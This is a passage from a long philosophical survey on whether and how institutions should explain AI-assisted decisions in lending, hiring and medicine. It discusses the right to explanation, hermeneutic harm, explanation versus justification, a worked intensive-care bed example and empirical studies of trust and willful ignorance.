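Vredenburgh also argues that decision-makers should not be free to choose whether to explain. An experiment described by D3 at Harvard supports this. Participants' incentives affected how often they avoided explanations of AI output, but this effect almost vanished when the researchers replaced demographic information with arbitrary details. Participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than explanations in general.

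Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that even a reliable and fair algorithm can undermine people's autonomy by hiding ways they could affect its output. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to an explanation on trust.

A person can have a right to an explanation without having a right to a different decision. If the teacher's rating was accurate, the city wronged her by not explaining it, but that does not mean she should get her job back. Until she has an explanation, however, she cannot tell whether the rating was accurate, so it is reasonable for her to contest it.

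### Doubts about the value of explanations

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises three problems for a right to explanation. First, it may be impossible to identify what made the difference to a complex system's decision. Second, the system has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. If a lender turns down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history, someone judging the lender's fairness needs to know whether loan history matters because it indicates responsible borrowing or only because it goes with being rich. Third, such a right would demand far more openness than anyone has demanded of bank managers.

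Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favors the rich or makes the courts more racist, that is enough reason to act, regardless of how it works internally.

Vredenburgh's version of the right to explanation avoids some of these problems because it asks for the institution's reasons, and a lender can say why it thinks loan history matters. Taylor points out that institutions often keep their reasons secret, but the right could require them to disclose those reasons. Some philosophers would go further and ask only why the decision is right, not how the system reached it.

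Judging outcomes also helps individuals less. An audit could show that a lender treats rich and poor applicants alike but miss an error in one applicant's recorded income. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well judging outcomes would protect people's autonomy.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that such a right would usually be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They allow for exceptions, such as when only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think these are too rare to support a right. It would be hard to find out how rare they are, because without an explanation nobody would notice these mistakes.

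Other skeptics doubt the methods for explaining AI more than the need for explanations. Babic and Cohen (2023, *Algorithmic Explainability*) call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather openly face the trade-offs of using opaque systems. Robbins (2025, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*) compares methods such as SHAP to a translation from a language that nobody can read. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Using such a method on a hiring system is like asking outsiders to guess what a hiring committee considered without speaking to its members.

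These criticisms could equally give people more reason to refuse, because an institution that offers an unreliable explanation has not met their demand for an explanation. They therefore do not show that people should accept unexplained decisions. Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models where people need to interpret them.

### Decisions that people cannot make sense of

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe a cost of AI decisions that can arise even when a system works exactly as intended. Hermeneutic harm is emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. ("Hermeneutic" means to do with interpretation.)

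In their first example, a multinational company summarily rejects a very well-qualified job applicant. When he asks why, the company tells him that an AI system screened his application using a massive number of data points, and that nobody can say which ones or how it weighted them.

The applicant expects employers to take strong candidates seriously and to have good reasons for rejecting them. Psychologists call such general expectations about the world global meaning. They conflict with his understanding of this particular event, its situational meaning, which is that the company rejected him at once and gave no reason. He could resolve the conflict by changing his view of the event, perhaps deciding that his application was weaker than he thought. Or he could change his expectations, perhaps concluding that hiring is a lottery. Without an explanation, he has little basis for doing either.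 If he remains stuck, his distress is a second harm on top of not getting the job, even if the company was right to prefer someone else.

An explanation has to suit the person who receives it. In another example, a bank refuses a business owner a loan and sends her a huge technical file that she cannot interpret. In a second version, the bank manager meets her, goes through the application in detail, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. She may then come to terms with the refusal even if she still disagrees with the bank's criteria. Rebera and colleagues think this is partly because the manager shows her respect. Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, similarly argues that explaining oneself can be part of treating someone as a moral equal, but doubts that an organization can do this, since it has no mental states.

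Sometimes even a perfect explanation would not help. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because stopping would probably have caused a pile-up. The pedestrian may fully understand this calculation and still be unable to reconcile it with the expectation that nobody will deliberately sacrifice them.

These examples show that hermeneutic harm is possible, but not how common it is. The harm also doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because it depends on people's expectations, which may be unreasonable. Rebera and colleagues accept that some people ought to adjust theirs. Less accurate decisions can cause the same harm, since a patient whose doctor missed a cancer may also struggle to make sense of what happened. Hermeneutic harm is therefore one harm to weigh against the benefits of accuracy. It is more likely to outweigh them in job screening than in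 cancer diagnosis, where an additional mistake can be fatal.

### Whether there is a right answer to check

The accuracy-alone argument assumes there is a right outcome. Robbins distinguishes AI outputs that people can verify from those they cannot. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but no test can show whether someone is a "good candidate" for a job, because hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. Strong performance in the job would not show it either, since the committee might have rejected someone better.

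Robbins concludes that explaining why a system classified a mole as cancerous has no ethical value, because the doctor can check the result. This argument works better for positive results than for negative ones. When the system classifies a mole as benign, the doctor may not order a biopsy, so a cancer could go undetected. In other cases, people learn whether the decision was correct too late to help, as with the mammograms, or never learn it. A lender, for example, cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

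In such cases, people have to rely on the system's record. If the record is good and covers people like them, refusing because the system seems cold or mysterious is probably a mistake. But a patient whose skin tone was rare in the test data has good reason to hesitate, as does a doctor who has relevant information that the system lacks.

An accuracy figure for a hiring system can only measure agreement with a chosen standard, such as a hiring committee's past choices. If the committee preferred men, a system could score well by preferring them too. Rebera and colleagues mention a screening tool, used by Amazon in 2014 and 2015, that systematically discriminated against women. Someone who refuses a "correct" decision of this kind may appreciate the system's accuracy but disagree with the values behind the standard.

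The table shows how the arguments fare in a clear example of each kind.

| Argument | Is this mole cancerous? | Who is the best candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| People should follow the more accurate system | Strong, if the tests covered similar patients | Weak, because accuracy depends on a disputed standard |
| Human decision-makers are opaque too | Strong, because their record can be compared with the system's | Weaker, because a committee can debate and defend its criteria |
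| Explanations improve outcomes | Researchers can test this | Researchers must first agree on what counts as improvement |
| People need explanations to advocate for themselves | Limited for the diagnosis, stronger for the treatment | Strong, because applicants can change what they offer or challenge the criteria |
| Unexplained decisions can cause hermeneutic harm | Applies, but a missed cancer is usually worse | Applies, and may outweigh a small gain in accuracy |

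Many decisions depend on both facts and values. Whether a woman has breast cancer is a matter of fact, but whether to recall her also depends on how many healthy women it is worth alarming to find one cancer. Two people could agree on how many false alarms the AI tool in the British study raised for each cancer it found, and still disagree about whether to accept its recalls. A patient can also accept a correct diagnosis and reasonably refuse the treatment most likely to prolong her life, because she cares more about how she spends the time she has.

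Requiring explanations may also do the most harm where people have the best grounds for demanding them. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that explanations can support self-advocacy only if they are true and can be independently checked. They argue that requiring such explanations would worsen open-ended decisions, in which people must discover the criteria as they go. For example, an employer who must give checkable reasons might favor years of experience over promising talent that is hard to describe. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, but that legality, fairness and trust can still require a full explanation in particular cases.

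### Persuasion and manipulation

If some refusals are mistakes, trying to change people's minds is not wrong in principle. But *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* notes that people expect a powerful organization to give appropriate reasons before they accept its decisions as morally legitimate. An organization can get people to accept its decisions without giving such reasons.

Hermeneutic harm makes this tempting because a false story could relieve the rejected applicant's distress as well as a true one. Like a story that passes Fisher's tests, an account can help people make sense of an event without being true. Rebera and colleagues warn that overemphasizing psychologically satisfying explanations would make it easier for bad actors to deceive people. Vredenburgh worries that a simplified account of a complex system could give people an illusion of understanding and leave more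 room for unfair decisions.

One way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation is that persuasion gives people reasons that bear on whether a decision is right and lets them judge for themselves, while manipulation misleads them or bypasses their judgment. This suggests asking whether a method would work just as well if the decision were wrong, and whether it would still work if people knew how and why the organization was using it.

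The bank manager seems to pass both. Her courtesy might make an unfair refusal easier to accept, but she also answers questions honestly and discusses the application in detail, which makes it easier for the business owner to find any mistake. By contrast, a lender might mention two factors that an applicant cannot dispute and leave out a third that came from an outdated record. Every sentence in that explanation may be true, but it steers her away from the one fact that could change the decision.

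An explanation can fail the first test even when no one intends to manipulate, as happened in the skin study. A company that knew such explanations fail the test and used them to increase compliance would be much harder to defend.

Manipulating people into accepting a system's decisions also pushes them to accept its mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which decisions are correct. A doctor who exaggerates the certainty of a correct diagnosis may save a patient who would otherwise have refused treatment. But if a hospital did this with 1,000 patients and the system was 90 percent accurate, it would be pressing 100 of them to accept a wrong diagnosis. Even when the diagnosis is right, the patient's choice of treatment depends on her own priorities, and the doctor would be overriding them.

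Manipulating professionals defeats the purpose of consulting them, which is to have an independent check. If a hospital wants its arbiters to accept more of an AI tool's recalls, it can show them how often similar recalls have led to a cancer diagnosis. That record would give them a good reason to change their minds, and the reason would weaken if the record got worse.

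## What an explanation in terms of values must contain

An AI tool's track record can give arbiters a good reason to accept its recalls without explaining how the tool works. A list of SHAP values helps explain how the tool works but doesn't give arbiters a good reason to accept its recalls. A value-laden explanation states which values a decision serves, which it gives up, and why. It needs both kinds of information, which an institution has to get from different sources.

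### Explaining and justifying

Explaining an output, in the narrow sense, means identifying what caused it, while justifying it means giving reasons why it is right or permissible. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research, according to which a justification "explains why a decision is a good one" but may not explain how the system made it.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of an act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

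A decision can be justifiable even if it had a bad cause. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her neighborhood, and she also has more debt than she could ever repay. The lender can justify the refusal by pointing to her debt, but it would be false to tell her that the debt caused the refusal.

Early expert systems applied rules taken from human specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) credits Swartout's XPLAIN, a program from 1983, as one of the first to justify its recommendations from background knowledge. The review warns that a justification can deceive. For example, telling doctors that the best physicians in the country contributed to a system could persuade them to adopt it without teaching them anything about its strengths and limits.

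### When the true cause makes a decision less acceptable

The credit model in Cedro and Martens' example counted a 22-year-old woman's sex slightly in her favor. A man with the same finances might ask why he did not get the same benefit, but he would have no reason to ask if the lender had not disclosed this.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested how people respond to such information when real money is at stake. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on actual $10,000 loans. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI system estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10 percent and the other's at above 90 percent.

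Some participants learned that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that this made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the two borrowers equally. It gives the relative increase as 40.6 percent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent. The result stayed the same when Chan accounted for how accurate participants expected the system to be. So the explanation seems to have led some people to override recommendations because they objected to the use of race and gender, whether or not they thought the prediction was right.

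People do not always respond this way. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants who saw that a model had used gender objected that gender should not decide the outcome, but explanations made their own decisions less equal between men and women. Röber and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people with little awareness of gender stereotypes were more likely to trust gender-biased systems.

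Whether people see a model as fair can also depend on whether it disadvantages their own group. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which some people faced a model biased in favor of men. Women rated its fairness 17.30 on average, while men rated it 18.92, almost the same as the average of 18.90 for an unbiased model. The bias did not reliably affect men's or women's willingness to keep interacting with the model, so a company that tracked only whether people stayed would not have noticed that women found it less fair.

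Whether a cause is objectionable depends partly on the kind of decision. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) compares COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, with an imagined model that estimates the risk of cancer. Suppose both give a man a higher risk because of his zip code, where police make more arrests and there is an old toxic-waste site. A doctor can reasonably cite the zip code as a reason for extra screening. If a judge cites it as a reason to deny parole, the man can reply that the decision should depend on what he would do, not on what his neighbors have done. The causal explanation has the same form in both cases, but it helps justify only the extra screening.

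### Trusting a model that nobody understands

Babic and Cohen, who called explainable AI "fool's gold," argue in a paper with Savulescu that institutions should justify AI decisions rather than explain them. Like Alex London, they point to medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands. People take paracetamol because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. Understanding an algorithm can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donated kidneys on sensible grounds, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car.

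They also doubt that current methods find the real causes. LIME, a method related to SHAP, explains one output by fitting a simple linear model to how the complex model behaves near that case. The linear model is accurate only near that case, so one that accounts for one applicant's refusal may not account for another's. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a talk in which Babic compared such methods to a court clerk who says a judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

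Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model if it is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. A model is justifiable only if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They compare checking this to an appeals court reviewing the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what actually motivated the judge.

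Their main example is Tom, who is 57th in a queue of 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 patients are all White, in their fifties and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. A hospital could try to justify a queue by how much each patient would benefit, or by a principle such as never considering race, but it is hard to see how either would justify this one. Babic and colleagues consider whether a coin toss that happened to produce the same order would be acceptable. They think random allocation might be justifiable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but probably not for organs in ordinary circumstances.

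This argument is persuasive about the inner workings of a model, which would be of little use to Tom, but less so about causes in general. A hospital could justify its kidney policy very well without discovering the penalty for red cars. An audit of outcomes would reveal the penalty only if someone thought to compare patients by the car they drove.

Babic and colleagues' own discussion of a flu outbreak also shows why causes matter. A hospital that treats the sickest patients first finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be justified if the White patients are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital cannot tell whether the policy is justified until it knows what caused the difference.

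They acknowledge an exception to the comparison with appeals courts, which is that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter however good the written opinion was. An applicant who was denied a loan because of her sex has a similar complaint, even if the lender can think of better reasons afterward.

In the earlier paper *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) wanted institutions to explain more, including how they designed the system. A company's algorithm rejects Nora, a competent job applicant, and she wants to know why. Kasirzadeh divides the answer into five parts: the training data, the learning process, the function the algorithm learned, how it represented Nora as a set of measurements, and the features that counted in her case. Most explainable AI methods address only the learned function and the features. They might show that a similar applicant, Aron, got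 the job because he had stayed longer in previous jobs, but not why the company treated staying in a job as a sign of merit.

In Kasirzadeh's framework, people should judge explanations by the reasons they give, the values at stake and the needs of their recipients, who include policymakers and ethicists as well as users and the people the decisions are about. On this view, choosing a mathematical objective for an algorithm also involves a normative claim that the objective is the right way to produce predictions about people.

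### Where values enter a model

Developers make value judgments when they choose what a model should predict. Sullivan describes a model that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those in most need and let others recover at home. This aim involves a trade-off between saving hospital resources and protecting the people sent home.

Choosing data also requires judging what can adequately stand in for the thing that matters. The pneumonia model relied on the assumption that patients who were unlikely to die in the hospital would also be unlikely to die at home. A simpler model trained on the same data revealed the problem by treating asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma had survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers inferred that their more accurate but opaque model had probably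 learned the same pattern, and they did not put it into use. A faithful explanation would have made the decision less acceptable, since a patient told she could go home because she had asthma would have had good reason to object.

Developers or users must also decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a woman has breast cancer. If a missed cancer has cost M and a needless recall has cost R, recalling her does less expected harm when:

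p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R ÷ (R + M)

If a missed cancer is 25 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1 ÷ 26, or about 3.8 percent. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 percent. Screening records can improve the estimate of p, but they cannot determine the ratio of M to R.

When arbiters in the British screening study rejected the AI tool's recalls, they turned down about 25 false alarms for each cancer. By this formula, accepting all of those recalls would have been better only if a missed cancer was at least about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. An arbiter who disagreed with the tool may have read the mammogram differently or weighed the errors differently, and a heatmap could help resolve only the first kind.

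Developers can build the same judgment into a model's loss function, the measure of error it is trained to minimize. The judgment then affects every output but does not appear in any list of factors, because it is not a fact about any patient.

### What to tell the person affected

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) recommends that explanations always specify what the system optimizes and connect this to the rationale for the decision, so that the person affected can evaluate it critically. Together with the arguments about causes and justifications, this suggests six things that a value-laden explanation should contain:

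1. The aim that the decision serves. A high chance of survival is a reason to treat someone first only if the hospital is trying to save as many lives as possible. Without the aim, a list of factors contains no reasons.
2. The value that it gives up. If a hospital mentions only what its decision achieves, the patient who loses cannot tell whether anyone considered what she lost.
3. Why the institution chose this trade-off, and who chose it. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that first treats the sickest patients, then switches to the poorest after it notices a racial imbalance. The overall numbers may end up balanced, but patients should know that the rule changed and why.
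4. The facts about this person that counted, including any that the institution would prefer not to mention. People need these facts to find errors and discrimination. As one of Woodruff and colleagues' participants put it, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."
5. What would change the outcome. This might be a corrected record, a smaller loan, or nothing that the person can control, in which case she should know that too.
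6. Who answers for the decision. Someone must be able to defend it, correct it and take the blame if it was unjustified.

The institution must supply the aim, the value given up and the reasons for the trade-off, because analysing the model cannot show that those reasons are good. The facts that affected the decision, and the changes that would have altered it, must come from the model through a method that describes it faithfully. If these two parts of the explanation do not match, there is a problem with the institution's system or its justification.

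An institution does not owe all this to everyone its outputs affect. Babic and colleagues think justifying each prediction in high-speed financial trading would make no sense, but they consider justifications especially important when an institution distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For decisions in between, they suggest letting people apply for a justification.

### An invented case: one bed and two patients

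In a hypothetical case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients with severe pneumonia. A model predicts that the first patient would have a 62 percent chance of surviving with the bed, and the second a 55 percent chance. The hospital gives the bed to the first patient, and a doctor has to explain the decision to the second patient's family.

The doctor could give them a list of factors:

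> Average predicted survival: 58%. Age: +5. Kidney function: −6. Blood pressure: −2. Your mother's predicted survival: 55%. The other patient's: 62%.

A story would be easier to follow:

> Your mother's infection has been hard on her. Her blood pressure fell and her kidneys began to fail. She is younger than most of our patients, which helped, but not enough. Another patient had a better chance, so we gave them the bed.

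An explanation in terms of values would contain more:

> We had one bed and gave it to the patient who was more likely to survive with it, because we try to save as many lives as we can. This meant that your mother did not get an equal chance at the bed, and that matters too. Our ethics committee considered drawing lots in cases like this but decided against it because they expected that more people would die. The model estimated your mother's chance of survival with the bed at 55 percent and the other patient's at 62. Her kidney results and blood pressure lowered her figure, and her age raised it. If those results are wrong, or another bed opens, we will reconsider immediately. I made this decision and I am responsible for it. If you want someone else to look at it, the senior doctor on duty can review it now.

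The family can use the list to check the kidney results, but not to learn why a higher percentage should decide who gets the kidney. The story has the same gap, which the word "so" makes easy to miss. The other patient's better chance leads to this decision only under a rule that somebody chose. The family can learn only from the third explanation that there was a rule and that the hospital could have chosen another.

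It also lets them ask how much the rule achieves. Suppose neither patient could survive without the bed and the predictions are accurate on average. In 100 cases like this one, the hospital's rule would save 62 people. Drawing lots would save 58.5, the average of 62 and 55, which is 3.5 fewer. For the mother, drawing lots would have meant a 27.5 percent chance of survival instead of none. Her family could accept every number and still think equal treatment justifies losing 3.5 more lives in every 100 cases. They could also ask whether the model is precise enough for a seven-point gap to mean anything.

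Stating the aim can also expose a mistake in the model's target. To save the most lives, the hospital needs to know how much difference the bed would make to each patient, and the model predicts only how they would do with it. Suppose that some patients can survive without intensive care:

| | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Difference the bed makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
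| Second patient | 55% | 10% | 45 points |

If the first patient gets the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.62 + 0.10 = 0.72. If the second gets it, the expected number is 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95. The hospital gave the bed to the wrong patient by its own standard, although the model's predictions were accurate. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem because their data showed how patients did with hospital treatment, not how they would have done without it. The family is unlikely to spot such a mistake from a list of factors or a story, because both explain only the 55 percent. Someone who knows the hospital's aim can ask whether the 55 percent is the right number to use.

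Even a doctor who wanted to be completely open could not tell the family everything, because the decision depended on a comparison with the other patient, who has a right to privacy. The doctor can give the family the rule and perhaps the other patient's percentage, but not the medical facts behind that percentage. An independent reviewer with access to both records could check the comparison.

### Which parts researchers have tested

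*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports the most direct test of whether appealing to values helps. Its three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, concerned robots that had to violate one norm to uphold another. Justifications, which were statements of the norms and values the action upheld, reduced moral disapproval and restored the robots' perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with the action.

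The researchers conclude that people blamed the robot for the action but still appreciated its general ability to make trustworthy decisions. Similarly, the mother's family might trust the hospital more while still believing it should have given her the bed. Disapproval and trust are also different from compliance, and the participants were judging a robot's action rather than a decision about their own lives.

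This result is also somewhat worrying, because if a justification can restore trust among people who think the action was wrong, it might do the same when the action really was wrong. Researchers could test this by having robots give equally fluent justifications for good and bad choices.

The evidence for the six contents is uneven. For those that nobody has tested as part of an appeal to values, the table includes studies of related explanations.

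| Content | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|
| The aim served | Tested with robots: naming the norms and values upheld reduced disapproval and restored trust |
| The value given up | Not tested separately in these studies |
| Why this trade-off, and who chose it | Not tested separately in these studies |
| The facts about the person that counted | Tested, with mixed results: outcome explanations reduced intentions to appeal in the Dublin study, but learning that race and gender had counted led Chan's participants to override the AI system |
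| What would change the outcome | Tested with people estimating house prices: Röber and colleagues found that ranges of alternatives increased reliance but single alternatives did not |
| Who answers for it | Tested only indirectly: people trusted advice more when humans kept the final say |

None of these experiments gave people all six together, so there is no direct evidence that a complete value-laden explanation, like the doctor's, would make a family more willing to accept the decision than a good story would. The case for it rests mostly on what it lets people check and challenge.

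### Systems with no values to report

When a hospital states the aim of its decision, it is describing its own policy, because a model that predicts survival does not itself aim to save lives. This is legitimate as long as the hospital really has that policy and the model serves it. The risk of a misleading explanation is greater if a language model writes it, because its account of the values behind a decision is also generated text and may have no connection with what produced the decision.

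People sometimes notice when a reason does not suit whoever gives it. In a study co-written by the psychologist Vonasch, a human or a robot offered people a cookie and $2, and mentioned having eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from the robot but not from the human. The implausible reason made them suspect hidden costs, trust the robot less and accept its offer less often. A chatbot that claims to care deeply about fairness may provoke similar suspicion. But suspicion offers people little protection against invented reasons that sound plausible.

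One alternative is to build systems whose goals and preferences are explicit. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, its goals and its plans for achieving them, so software can read the reasons for an action directly from the agent's program. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from a colleague named Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop.

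Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card of its own, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Someone may only ask the contrastive question of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's. That answer has two parts: its own card was available, and it preferred it.

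Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analyzed responses from 104 people. For both systems, median trust was half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust if they are too long or complex, so covering six kinds of content in one conversation with a distressed family may also reduce trust.

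These explanations are faithful, but they don't explain why the agent has its preferences. The coffee agent prefers the kitchen to the shop because a programmer ranked them that way. Winikoff notes that designers can add the effects of each option on the agent's values, which would show, for example, that the agent chose the kitchen to save money. The designers would still have to justify ranking money above quality.

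Systems with explicit rules can also show that they ranked one rule above another. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot answers questions about a shopping trip, such as why it did not leave the store with everything, which rules it would have broken by doing so, and why that would have been worse. The type of explanation affected how much people trusted the robot to obey norms "in a principled way," and accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their ratings. This design works best where designers can write the rules down, and a model that learns to predict survival from thousands of records has no such list of rules.

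Babic and colleagues would leave justification to people rather than AI. They argue that facts cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt, and that a system trained on public opinion could learn only what most people believe is right. The majority has sometimes been wrong, as when many people accepted slavery.

### Disagreement and flattery

A hospital can explain its values clearly to a family that rejects them. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants judged algorithms for deciding on bail. Non-White participants rated an "affirmative" algorithm, which gives priority to historically marginalized people, 0.79 points fairer than White participants did. The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of the ordinary or discriminatory algorithms. An explanation that made the affirmative aim explicit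 would therefore probably please some people and put off others.

People can also agree on a decision for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that an adviser can reach a person's preferred conclusion without sharing that person's values. Two committee members might both support the hospital's rule, one because it saves lives and the other because it stops doctors from favoring patients they like. They would disagree about a case in which a doctor's discretion would save more lives.

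Explanations may even change which values people act on. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on fairness criteria in parole decisions. Most measures of sex and race bias were lower when people had AI help with these explanations than when they decided alone, though this comparison does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI help. The study found no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily. The researchers suggest that participants may have shifted toward the values built into the explanations. If so, whoever chooses the fairness criterion has some influence over parole officers who read the explanations, which is a good reason to identify that person.

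Since people respond to different values, an institution may want to give each person the reasons they will like. The hospital could tell one family that it acted to save lives and another that it acted to treat everyone by the same rule. Both statements might be true, but if the hospital chooses between them by guessing what each family wants to hear, neither family learns what determined the decision. This is a form of flattery, and it is equally effective at getting people to accept bad decisions.

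In Sullivan's discussion of online shopping, a retailer that explains its product recommendations to increase trust or sales can test different wordings and keep the most effective one, whether or not it describes the system accurately. Babic and colleagues similarly warn against using justifications as an "opiate" to placate people and suppress criticism.

Tailored explanations can also be more useful to some people than to others. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a lender could give its preferred applicants simple, useful advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and give others advice that is difficult or impossible to follow. Every explanation could be accurate, but only the preferred applicants would have a realistic chance of changing the outcome.

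A hospital can reasonably adapt the wording, order and medical detail of an explanation to each family, but the aim, the value given up and the reason for the trade-off should stay the same. One check is whether the doctor would be comfortable if two families compared the explanations they were given.

### People who would rather not know

Even a good explanation has no effect if the decision-maker avoids it. Chan let participants choose whether to see the AI system's prediction and whether to see the reasons for it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent chose to see the prediction but only about 45 percent an explanation.

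Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same incentive as the lender. The second group was more likely to look at predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations, according to Altiorem. The gap was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to auditing the system for fairness, and it almost disappeared when the explanations left out demographic details. Chan interprets the avoidance as willful ignorance, which let participants follow a profitable recommendation without having to know that it penalized someone for race or gender.

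When other participants could penalize people who had accepted biased recommendations for the lender's benefit, they took away an average of 13.3 percent of those people's earnings. Penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the recommendations. An institution that leaves explanations optional may therefore lose public trust as well as the chance to catch discrimination.

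People also undervalue explanations when they have nothing to hide. In a second experiment, an AI system rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that a rating based on the gap was probably too harsh. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan guided participants through the reasoning. Likewise, a doctor who knows something about a patient that the model does not may fail to see that this knowledge makes the model's reasons more useful to read.
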